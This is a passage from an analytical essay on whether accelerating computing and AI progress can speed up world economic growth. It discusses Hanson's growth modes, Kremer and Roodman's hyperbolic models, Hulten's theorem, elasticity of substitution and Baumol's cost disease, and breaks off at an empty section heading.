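Prices for AI hardware have since improved faster. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025 is a continuous rate of 40%, about the pace of the 1950s and 1960s but below the rates of 1985 to 2006. Computing regained that earlier pace, at least for the kind of calculation AI needs, by moving to a different design of integrated circuit.

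### The rising cost of Moore's law

In Kurzweil's model, growth in knowledge is proportional to the resources that go into it. Chips allow a direct test, because the industry has tried to double the number of transistors on a chip every two years for half a century. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip plants have also become more expensive. Nagy and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that the cost of a plant was doubling every three years.

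If the growth rate had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, the doubling time would have dropped from two years to about six weeks, but it did not fall. Those researchers also had vastly better computers than their predecessors, which should have accelerated growth even more according to Kurzweil's equations.

The figures fit the version of the model with diminishing returns, in which the exponent φ is below 1. In that version, growth holds steady when research effort grows at (1 − φ) times the rate of progress. Research effort rose 18-fold over about four decades, which is roughly 7% a year. A doubling every two years is progress of about 35% a year, so 1 − φ is about 0.2 and φ is about 0.8. Even this small shortfall from Kurzweil's value of 1 has large effects. If the number of researchers had stopped growing, the rate of progress would have halved in about 14 years.

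The calculation uses transistor counts as a crude measure of knowledge, and it provides little evidence about computing beyond chips. But it does show that a feedback loop can exist and still be too weak to produce acceleration.

### AI in 2025 and 2026

Better software can cut the cost of a result without making calculations any cheaper, and the price series leave this out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured one part of it: how quickly the computing needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability has fallen. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Then they assumed that

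C = k · log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the computing used to train it, k is the gain from more computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Within a family of models trained by the same recipe b stays fixed, so the differences between large and small members reveal k. Ho and colleagues got an average k of 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

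At that rate the requirement halves in under five months. If hardware also gives 49% more computation per dollar each year, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability would fall about ninefold a year. That is three times the continuous rate in Nordhaus's fastest decade. But the estimate of algorithmic improvement is based on three model families with four members each, and its plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. It is also an average over several years, so it cannot show whether algorithms are improving faster than before.

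The capability scale is more informative about acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. When they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, so this result needs outside support. Some comes from Epoch AI, which reports that the length of task AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. But Epoch AI found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools.

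The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to work through a problem at length before answering. This training follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noticed that each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and was fairly constant before and after. If both jumps came from reasoning training, AI progress in these years looks more like Nordhaus's breaks than like Kurzweil's smooth curve.

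Pretraining has had a different history. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text, here the company's own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

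This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Two broader capability indices show no matching break in 2026, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which might explain the mismatch between loss and capability.

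The recent fall in loss is steep partly because loss was nearly flat before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it fixed the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary research arrived together. If so, the company was catching up, and the fast rate should not last.

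Reasoning training is the stronger candidate for a new paradigm, and Ho and colleagues call it a paradigm shift. It became the main source of progress at OpenAI while pretraining was flat, much as Kurzweil's account would predict. But it builds on pretrained models rather than replacing them, and pretraining then improved faster than before, which should not happen if a method is near its limits. The fall in loss looks like renewed progress within an existing method. Both kinds of training run on integrated circuits, so neither is a new paradigm by Kurzweil's measure, which is calculations per second per dollar.

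AI may also be strengthening the feedback loop in which computers help design better computers. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of the daily cost of AI use by the company's median researcher, which rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 by June and roughly $600 by late August. Loss had already started to fall faster in February, so heavy use of AI by typical researchers can't have started the acceleration, though a few people may have used it much more. If the extra spending speeds up research, the effect should appear mainly in models that OpenAI trained after that summer.

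## What makes a period of history a distinct growth mode?

In Hanson's account in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum), a new growth mode begins only when the growth rate of the whole economy rises by a very large factor and stays at the higher level. He found two such changes in two million years. Progress in computing sped up sharply in the mid-1980s, but growth in world product did not. Hanson looked at the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2003 and found fairly steady growth, with no acceleration that he could trace to any particular technology.

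### The data and the first fit

Hanson used De Long's estimates of world product for the last 12,000 years. For earlier dates, Hanson replaced the guesses De Long had used, which were published in 1960, with two newer population estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BC. The growth rate of the hunting mode therefore depends on very few numbers. Growing from 10,000 people to the roughly four million alive when farming began takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years.

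Hanson first modelled world product W as a sum of exponentials:

W(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term has its own starting size A and doubling time T, and grows at a constant rate. At first a slow term is by far the largest. Eventually a faster one overtakes it, and the total starts growing at the faster rate. In the May 2000 version of his paper, Hanson needed four terms for a good fit, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

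The 58-year term is the largest from 1730 to 1903, but it doesn't match any obvious way of life. Hanson thought it appeared only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a sum of exponentials allows.

### A formula for fast and slow transitions

He therefore replaced addition with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs:

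C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the contribution of the old mode, y is the contribution of the new one, and a is the power. When a is 1, the total is x plus y. When a is above 1, the total is less than that sum, as it might be if two ways of life competed for the same land. When a is between 0 and 1, the total is more than the sum, because each mode makes the other more productive.

The power also sets the speed of the transition. If x grows at the rate g_x and y at the faster rate g_y, the total grows at a weighted average of the two:

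g = (1 − w) · g_x + w · g_y, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

Since x and y are exponentials, the weight w follows an S-curve:

w(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(g_y − g_x)(t − t₀)))

At the date t₀ the two contributions are equal and the growth rate is halfway between the old and the new. The growth rate takes about 4.4 / (a(g_y − g_x)) years to go from 10% to 90% of the way, so halving the power a doubles the length of the transition. If a is negative, the weight moves towards the slower-growing part, and the faster one never takes over, however large it becomes.

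Economists usually describe this property with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. For a power a below 1, the elasticity equals 1/(1 − a), so a negative power means an elasticity below 1.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Power a | Time from 10% to 90% of the change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | at the start of the data | – | – |
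| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 | 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 | 430 years |

The first four columns come from Hanson's May 2000 version, and the last follows from the formula. In the October 2000 abstract, Hanson kept the three modes and wrote, in round numbers, that each multiplied world product by a few hundred and grew a hundred times faster than the one before.

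Hanson attributed the two powers to how the modes interacted. Farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, so farming replaced hunting abruptly. But better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming, so the two grew together for a long time. The power of 0.094 corresponds to an elasticity of 1.1, which is barely high enough for industry to take over.

Industry became the largest term only in 2020, which may seem odd. The LessWrong discussion *phase transitions and agi* suggests that this is because countries industrialised at different times, and a single curve for the whole world combines their separate transitions into one long one. Hanson himself thought the change was not yet complete.

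Hanson preferred the CES model, although its total squared error was only 8.5% smaller than the sum's and its predictions have been less accurate. When he fitted both models to the data up to 1900, the sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the next century and the CES model predicted 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. For 2000 to 2019, the sum implies growth by a factor of 2.4 and the CES model by a factor of 2.7, but world product only doubled, according to David Roodman's study for Open Philanthropy, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The 6.3-year doubling time is thus an extrapolation, and the economy has not been approaching it. A doubling time of about 15 years better describes industrial growth so far.

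### Inventions that leave the growth rate alone

In his essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, Hanson argued that most big changes are part of a growth mode and do not raise its growth rate. He left language, fire, writing, printing presses, steam engines, electricity and radio off his list of turning points. He didn't know what had caused the few increases in the growth rate, but thought there were at most five causes.

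On his account, electricity was still important. An economy needs a constant supply of improvements to keep growing at 3% a year, and electricity provided a large part of that supply for decades. Without it, growth might well have slowed, just as progress in computing would have slowed without new paradigms.

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson described two opposing forces on the growth rate. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. He also expected the world economy to improve more smoothly than any single industry, because it has the most parts and nearly everyone contributes to improving them. This explains why growth within a mode is smooth, but not why the two forces balance so well that the rate stays constant for centuries.

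Hanson also had to explain why people did not switch to a faster mode earlier. He suggested that each mode requires a minimum size, density or level of technology. Farming may have been impossible until there were enough hunters, and industry until there were enough farmers. A new mode could then grow at its own fast rate on a small scale long before it affected the whole economy. Hanson looked for such forerunners of industry and identified scientific journals as a possible one.

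### How quickly a fast part takes over

Suppose that a fast-growing part of the economy has a share s of total output and doubles every F years, while the rest doubles every R years. If neither slows down, the fast part makes up half of the economy after

t = log₂((1 − s)/s) / (1/F − 1/R)

years. A part that starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every two years, alongside a remainder that doubles every 15, needs 9.96 / 0.433, or 23 years.

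| Years from the start | Fast part's share of output | Doubling time of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 14.9 years |
| 10 | 2% | 13.3 years |
| 15 | 8% | 9.7 years |
| 20 | 29% | 5.2 years |
| 23 | 50% | 3.5 years |
| 30 | 89% | 2.2 years |

Little seems to happen in the first decade, and then the whole economy changes pace within about fifteen years. The starting share makes little difference, since a part of the economy that starts one-tenth as large needs less than eight extra years to have the same effect.

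Computing has had far longer than this. If the value of its output had doubled every two years from one millionth of world product in 1945, it would have reached half of world product by 1991, and the world economy would now be growing by more than 30% a year. The number of calculations grew at least that fast, but their total value did not, because the price of each calculation fell so quickly.

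The 23-year figure assumes that the two parts simply add up. If they complemented each other as strongly as farming and industry do in Hanson's CES model, a part with the same 0.1% share would need about 245 years to reach a 50% share. After 80 years it would have added only 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, too little to detect reliably in world product statistics. The history of computing therefore rules out a rapid takeover like farming's, but not the start of a very slow one.

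Hanson had argued elsewhere that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies like the computer, so no single one was likely to start a period of very fast growth quickly. When Finney reposted the essay, he asked how Hanson could reconcile this with forecasting a new mode. In the essay, Hanson argues that a technology able to replace human labour would be different, because about 70% of world income pays for labour.

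### Thin data and few transitions

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel judged most pre-industrial figures extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, the population estimates that the economist Michael Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Hanson's series has the same weakness, since De Long and Kremer both took their population figures for this period from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally made up numbers.

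In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 could determine whether growth appears faster in the fifteen centuries after that date than in the millennia before it. The actual error could easily be larger. The evidence for a great acceleration around the Industrial Revolution is much stronger, and Garfinkel was confident that it happened.

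Hanson agreed that the early data are poor, and looked to archaeology for another test. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he predicted that growth had accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. He saw support in new finds suggesting that stone-tipped spears were 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan had many features of later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution in human behaviour, but they fit his CES model badly, because with a power of 2.4, farming would not have doubled the hunters' growth rate until about 7900 BC.

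The small number of transitions is a more serious problem for forecasting. Hanson assumed that the next speedup would resemble the earlier ones. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and, in the CES model, 140 times faster with industry. He added a third case from before human history. The largest animal brains had doubled in size every 34 million years, and the human growth that followed was 150 times faster. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by these factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the October 2000 abstract, Hanson says only that the doubling time might be days, and that the evidence for this is weak.

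The date of the next growth mode is even harder to predict. If the industrial mode had multiplied world product by as much as hunting or farming did before ending, the next mode would have begun in 1996 or 1976. If it lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the next mode will begin in 2072. Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, saw no strong reason to expect the timing or speed of growth modes to follow any pattern, though he thought Hanson's extrapolation was a reasonable best guess if they do.

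### One continuous acceleration

The main rival theory has no modes at all. In a 1993 paper, Kremer argued that more people have more ideas, that better ideas let the land feed more people, and that growth therefore speeds up as population rises. In symbols, if y is the size of the population or the economy,

growth rate of y = s · y^B

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. This is Sandberg's equation for knowledge with B in place of φ − 1, so any positive B makes y infinite at a finite date. On this theory too, what matters is the size of the total, so a fast sector affects overall growth only as far as it enlarges total output or the number of people with ideas.

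Kremer estimated B at 1.22 for population. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) estimates it at 0.55 for world product since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output makes the economy grow about 46% faster. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* used De Long's series and got a similar range of 0.5 to 0.75, but found that growth had fallen far behind the trend during the twentieth century.

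Roodman's model includes random shocks, such as epidemics, so it gives a range of possible outcomes for each date. He tested it by predicting each observation after fitting the model only to earlier data. World product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of his predictions, and all four observations since 1990 were low relative to them. Roodman took the nineteenth-century results as strong evidence of a break with the past, which supports Hanson's view. In the model, output also almost certainly becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman read this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, not as a literal forecast.

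Roodman also criticised Hanson's equations for implying that every later mode already existed two million years ago and was growing at its own constant rate, but was too small to notice. Running the farming term backwards gives farming an initial output of about 10⁻⁶⁵⁰ of one person's subsistence income. Hanson's suggestion that each mode needs a minimum scale is more plausible, but the equations he fitted do not include it.

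Roodman argues that constant growth is hard to explain. When people can reinvest output in every input, including technology, standard models typically produce either decline or ever-faster growth. They produce steady growth only if economists assume that some input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Yet income per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, which fits a growth mode better than it fits continuous acceleration.

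Christiano argued on statistical grounds for continuous acceleration. A model with three exponentials has more adjustable parameters, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it, and he thought it fitted the data after 1500 very badly. British history partly supports him. *phase transitions and agi* cites British growth rates of 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and 2% from then until the early twentieth century. Even the earlier rate means a doubling time of about 115 years, compared with 909 for the farming mode, so Britain had either left that mode well before factories arrived or never been typical of it.

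Another challenge is that productivity may not grow exponentially within the industrial mode. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity, meaning how much people produce with given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate gradually falls. He found that the yearly amount jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found the same pattern of roughly constant yearly increases for the United States. World product also depends on population and capital, so it could still grow exponentially, but these results make it less likely that a steady percentage rate is a basic feature of industrial economies.

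Garfinkel concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the record at least as well as a long acceleration. Karnofsky leaned toward a long acceleration but called the fit ambiguous, and thought perfect data might show a mixture of the two. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found such a mixture in population figures since 10,000 BC. Growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BC and then accelerated slowly. Around 1693 it abruptly became about four times faster, and it kept accelerating until it fell below that trend after 2000. Yakovenko calculated that if the slower acceleration had continued past 1693, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people instead of eight billion.

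## Why can one sector race ahead while total growth stays the same?

Whether the world economy sped up in steps or in one long acceleration, each sector affects total growth in proportion to its size. Economists add sectors up with the growth-accounting formula

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

where gᵢ is the growth rate of a sector's output and sᵢ is its output share. Suppose that computing makes up 5% of output and grows by 40% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. As continuous rates these are 33.6% and 2.0%, so total output grows at

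0.05 × 33.6% + 0.95 × 2.0% ≈ 3.6%

a year. Computing supplies a little under half of that growth.

Now suppose that vacuum tubes reach their limit and transistors replace them. If computing's output keeps growing by 40% a year and its share stays at 5%, it still adds 1.7 percentage points, and total growth remains 3.6%. The new paradigm is still valuable, because without it computing might have slowed to the pace of the rest of the economy, cutting total growth to 2%. But total growth rises only if the new paradigm makes computing grow faster than before or gives it a larger share of output.

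Even accelerating returns would add little to total growth if computing's share of the economy stayed fixed. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, the growth rate of computing takes 57 years to double. Doubling it from 33.6% would add another 1.7 percentage points to total growth, spread over those 57 years.

### Hulten's theorem and its limits

Firms buy from each other, so an improvement in one sector also helps the sectors that use its products. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten worked out how much such an improvement adds to total output. Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that the percentage change in total output equals the percentage change in the sector's efficiency times its sales as a fraction of GDP. If oil producers get 1% less oil from the same inputs, and their sales are 2% of GDP, then GDP falls by 0.02%.

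Surprisingly, the shape of the supply chain doesn't matter. This is because a product's price in a perfectly competitive economy equals the value of one more unit to every buyer, so its sales already measure what it is worth to everyone further down the chain.

The theorem is exact only for small changes. When oil supplies fell in the 1970s, users could not easily do without oil, so its price soared and its sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. By then, Baqaee notes, the same disruption did four times as much damage. The price of computing, by contrast, has kept falling. If people need computing the way they need oil, its share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and each further improvement adds less to total output.

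The theorem can also miss effects that take years to build up. Baqaee and Hannes Malmberg estimate that a US trade war could reduce American consumption by 2.6% once firms have adjusted their stock of buildings and equipment, compared with 0.6% if that stock stayed fixed. Cheaper computers presumably have the opposite effect, because they encourage firms to invest more. A computing sector's long-run contribution to growth could then be several times an estimate based on its sales, but multiplying a steady contribution by a fixed amount would not make growth speed up.

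### Performance and value

When calculations become a thousand times cheaper, people buy more of them. Whether they also spend more depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise for each 1% fall in price. With a constant elasticity ε, purchases rise by a factor of 1,000^ε and spending changes by a factor of 1,000^(ε − 1).

| Price elasticity | Calculations bought | Spending on calculations |
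|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as many | 1/32 as much |
| 1 | 1,000 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.25 | 5,600 times as many | 5.6 times as much |
| 2 | 1 million times as many | 1,000 times as much |

If price-performance improves a thousandfold, each calculation costs a thousandth as much, so people would have to buy a million times as many for spending to rise a thousandfold. Calculations count toward world product at their price, so the same improvement can go with a large, small or even shrinking contribution to growth.

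Until 1996, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, used that method to recalculate US growth in 1998 with several base years. The economy grew by 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. The last figure overstates how much richer Americans became, because it values the computers they bought in 1998 at 1970 prices, which were so high that they would have bought very few.

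Measuring output at old prices can exaggerate growth and even make steady growth appear to accelerate. FRBSF Economic Letter's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) describes a hypothetical economy that makes only computers and oranges, with 10% more computers every year and a constant number of oranges. People always spend half their income on each. At first-year prices, output grows by 5% at first, 9.2% after 25 years and eventually almost 10%. Measured growth rises, although neither sector has sped up, because the additional computers are valued at a price nobody pays any more, and computers eventually make up nearly all of measured output.

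BEA had long known of this bias, which arises because the goods whose output grows fastest tend to be those whose prices fall, or rise least. Since 1996 it has used a chained index. For each pair of neighbouring years, it calculates growth at the earlier year's prices and at the later year's, takes the geometric mean, and links the yearly results. According to Whelan, the result is very close to the share-weighted formula at the start of this section, with each share averaged over the two years. In the economy of computers and oranges, the chained index gives steady growth of 4.9% a year.

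To some extent, prices understate what cheap computing is worth. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, considers the camera in an iPhone 6, which cost about 20 dollars to include and took pictures about as good as those of a separate camera costing 100 to 200 dollars. He cites an estimate by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that the number of photos taken worldwide had risen about twentyfold. Nordhaus valued the extra photos at roughly 25 billion dollars a year, about a tenth of what US consumers spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access. Official figures may miss this benefit, but it is modest for a twentyfold increase, since people take most of the extra photos only because they cost almost nothing.

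### A two-sector economy

The growth-accounting formula gives total growth for any set of shares, but the shares themselves change as prices fall. To see how, combine computing, x, and everything else, y, in a CES function:

Y = (αx^a + (1 − α)y^a)^(1/a), where a = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two and α is computing's initial share, 0.05. Both x and y start at 1. As before, x grows by 40% a year and y by 2%.

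In a competitive market, each product's price equals the amount that one more unit adds to Y. Multiplying price by quantity for each product and dividing one result by the other gives the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else:

s/(1 − s) = α/(1 − α) · (x/y)^a

The ratio x/y grows at a continuous rate of 0.3365 − 0.0198 = 0.3167, so after t years

s/(1 − s) = (0.05/0.95) · e^(0.3167at)

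With an elasticity of 2, a equals one half. After ten years the right-hand side is 0.0526 × e^1.583, or 0.256, and computing's share is 0.256/1.256, or 20.4%. Total growth is 0.204 × 33.65% + 0.796 × 1.98%, or 8.4% a year. The other entries in the table come from the same steps.

| Elasticity of substitution | Yearly fall in computing's relative price | Share after 10 years | Total growth after 10 years | Share after 20 years | Total growth after 20 years |
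|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | 0.2% | 2.05% | 0.01% | 1.98% |
| 1 | 27% | 5% | 3.6% | 5% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 15% | 20% | 8.4% | 56% | 19.6% |

Computing output grows 37% a year relative to everything else. With an elasticity of 1, its relative price falls just enough to offset this, so computing's share of spending stays constant. With an elasticity of 0.5, people have little use for more computing without more of everything else to go with it. Producers can sell the extra output only by cutting its relative price almost in half every year, so computing's share of spending falls quickly. With an elasticity of 2, people readily give up other things for computing, and its share rises along the same kind of S-curve as industry's does when it overtakes farming in Hanson's model. In this case, the economy is doubling every three and a half years after twenty years.

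Computing output grows about 840-fold in twenty years in all three cases, whatever the elasticity. Forecasting growth in the whole economy therefore also requires knowing how easily computing replaces other things.

The elasticity also determines how much even unlimited computing could raise total output. If computing grows a thousandfold while everything else stays fixed, total output rises 6.4-fold with an elasticity of 2, by 41% with an elasticity of 1, and by 5.3% with an elasticity of 0.5. In the last case, even an infinite amount of computing would add hardly anything more.

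Fixing computing's output growth at 40% in every case is artificial, since a sector whose product has few uses would not expand so quickly. Nordhaus instead fixes productivity growth and lets workers and other inputs move between sectors. The spending ratio then changes at σ − 1 times the gap in productivity growth, rather than (σ − 1)/σ times the gap in output growth. If productivity grows by 40% a year in computing and 2% elsewhere, with no growth in inputs, total growth after ten years is 2.3% a year with an elasticity of 0.5 and 19.6% a year with an elasticity of 2. The timing differs from the case with fixed output growth, but total growth still slows when the elasticity is below 1 and accelerates when it is above 1.

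An elasticity only a little above 1 has small effects for a long time. In an example Nordhaus based on consumer spending, computers have a 2% share in 2000, their relative price falls by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. After ten years their share reaches 2.6%, which is close to the actual figure, and total growth is 0.06 percentage points higher. At that pace, computers would take about 155 years to make up half of consumer spending.

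### Baumol's cost disease

When the elasticity is below 1, slow sectors take up a growing share of spending and pull total growth towards their own rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* retells the best-known example, the string quartet. A Beethoven quartet takes four musicians as long to play now as it did two centuries ago. But the musicians could take other jobs, so their pay has to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has risen. If those wages grow by 2% a year, the cost of a performance rises sevenfold in a century.

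The name "Baumol's disease" is misleading in one respect, because a string quartet becomes more expensive only relative to other goods. A society whose other sectors grow more productive can afford more concerts than before. But its growth slows if people keep buying concerts, medical care and schooling as their relative prices rise, because a growing share of spending then goes to activities whose productivity hardly improves.

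Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested this on US industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth clearly had rising relative prices and falling relative output, and shifts between sectors tended to lower overall productivity growth. Slow industries also tended to take a larger share of spending, but he later called that relationship only marginally significant. The 2023 article *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* argues that the model still explains why prices in health, education and the arts rise faster than the prices of goods.

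Consumer spending shows the same tendency. Nordhaus compared prices and spending in 89 categories of US consumption between 1929 and 2012, and found that the products whose prices fell fastest lost a slight share of spending. Because shares changed so little, the effect on total growth was only about 0.1 percentage points a year. These results put the typical elasticity a little below 1, a level at which total growth slowly declines.

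Information technology is a partial exception to the pattern. Nordhaus found that six categories, including internet services and telephones, took a rising combined share of consumer spending in every period he examined, even as their prices fell. But the products whose prices fell fastest did not consistently gain the most share, so new products and higher incomes may explain the rise as much as substitution does.

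He also estimated elasticities from the share of each type of asset in the stock of private capital. For computers and related equipment, the estimate was 1.33 for 1965 to 1989, 1.05 for 1989 to 2000 and 0.60 for 2000 to 2015. For software, it was 2.65, 3.64 and 1.25 over the same periods. Firms kept shifting their investment towards software, while computers' share of the capital stock's value stopped rising and then fell, even though computers kept improving. The estimates are crude because they treat any change in the shares as substitution. Still, they suggest that the hardware Kurzweil charted has been close to the case in which fast improvement does not change total growth.

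### Bottlenecks and races to invest

Hanson reached a similar conclusion by asking what would make investors fund faster growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he argued that a technology speeds up the economy only if it raises the return on the worst project that anyone still chooses to fund, so a few projects with very high returns are not enough.

Hanson's first reason was bottlenecks. Most production needs many inputs, such as land, energy, several kinds of skilled labour, transport and legal approval, and when one improves faster than the rest, the others limit output. In 1998, computer hardware was quickly getting cheaper, but training people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them was not. Hanson also expected that making electricity generation almost free would have only a minor effect at first, because most of what customers paid was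 for delivery.

Bottlenecks also limit how much time faster computing can save. Suppose a job takes 100 days, of which computing takes ten. Doubling the computer's speed saves five days, doubling it again saves another two and a half, and an infinitely fast computer would save ten in total. Hanson thought people had been too quick to assume that the economy would come to double as fast as computing, because they pictured most economic activity as fundamentally computation and communication.

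Competition is the second obstacle. If a project gets more profitable every year as technology improves, investors who could wait would start it when the return was very high. But nobody owns the right to most future projects, so rivals start them as soon as they expect an ordinary return. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it very profitable opportunities, but rivals had already spent heavily competing for that position. Such competition uses up the extra return, so a technology that makes some projects much more productive may not change the growth rate at all if investors see it coming.

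This argument has a gap. The race mainly uses up what investors would have earned, while other people can also benefit from a project, for instance by copying its methods. Hanson allowed for such benefits in a small model. Let v be the fraction of the world's capital that people use to make more capital, and i the fraction of an investment's return that the investor keeps. Let p be the rate at which people discount the future, and n the growth rate of population. With Hanson's standard assumption about attitudes to risk, total consumption grows at

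G = v(p − n)/(i − v)

and the total return on the worst funded project, including benefits to others, is G/v. For 1995 he used p = 3%, n = 1.4%, v = 34% and, somewhat arbitrarily, i = 50%. These values give growth of 3.4% and a total return of 10%. For growth to rise to 6.4%, v would have to reach 40% and the return on the worst project would have to rise to 16%, even though investors would be funding more projects than before. A better computer would not have that effect unless it improved almost every kind of investment.

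The formula does allow explosive growth as v approaches i. This requires that investments benefit people other than the investor, and that even the worst projects offer enormous returns. Hanson inferred that v had risen from 13% of i in 1750 to 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. He extended this trend and thought that the accumulation of all technologies might bring v to 100% of i by about 2150.

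That forecast is weak. Hanson calculated the ratios from historical growth rates, so the rising line mostly reflects faster growth during industrialisation, and the 1750 figure is based on two countries. World product is growing about as fast now as in his 1995 figures. His requirement that a technology improve the worst investment that still gets funded is more useful than the date, because it doesn't depend on the trend continuing.

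### Thousands of staggered S-curves

Another argument builds on Hanson's point in IEEE Spectrum that the world economy improves more smoothly than any single industry. Total growth can stay steady despite upheaval in individual sectors. The effect is easy to calculate if each sector follows its own S-curve and the curves start at different times.

If a technology accounts for 0.1% of output, keeps a constant share of spending and eventually becomes ten times better, it adds 0.001 × ln 10, or about 0.23%, to total output over its lifetime. If nine such technologies started every year, the economy would keep growing at about 2% a year. At any moment, some would be improving quickly while others levelled off. A new paradigm in computing is one of the nine or so new technologies needed that year for the economy to keep growing at its usual rate.

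If technologies throughout the economy replaced each other twice as fast, with the same gain each time, total growth would double. If only computing technologies did, total growth would rise by the amount computing already contributed, which is 1.7 percentage points in the example where computing has a 5% share.

Averaging also smooths out random variation in growth. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important technologies, and the growth rate of each typically varies by ten percentage points around its average. If they vary independently, total growth typically varies by 10/√1,000, or about 0.3 points. With ten technologies, it would vary by about 3.2 points.

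The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the technologies vary independently, which they may not. If the correlation between any two of the 1,000 is 0.1, the variation in the total rises from 0.3 points to 3.2, as if there were only ten independent technologies. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most of the economy uses and that keeps prompting further inventions. It could produce such a correlation by setting off many S-curves at once. Hanson observed that no particular technology had much visible effect on world product between 1950 and 2003, which suggests that the inventions prompted by computers were spread over many years. A large surge could still occur if such inventions arrived close together.

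### When computers improve everything else

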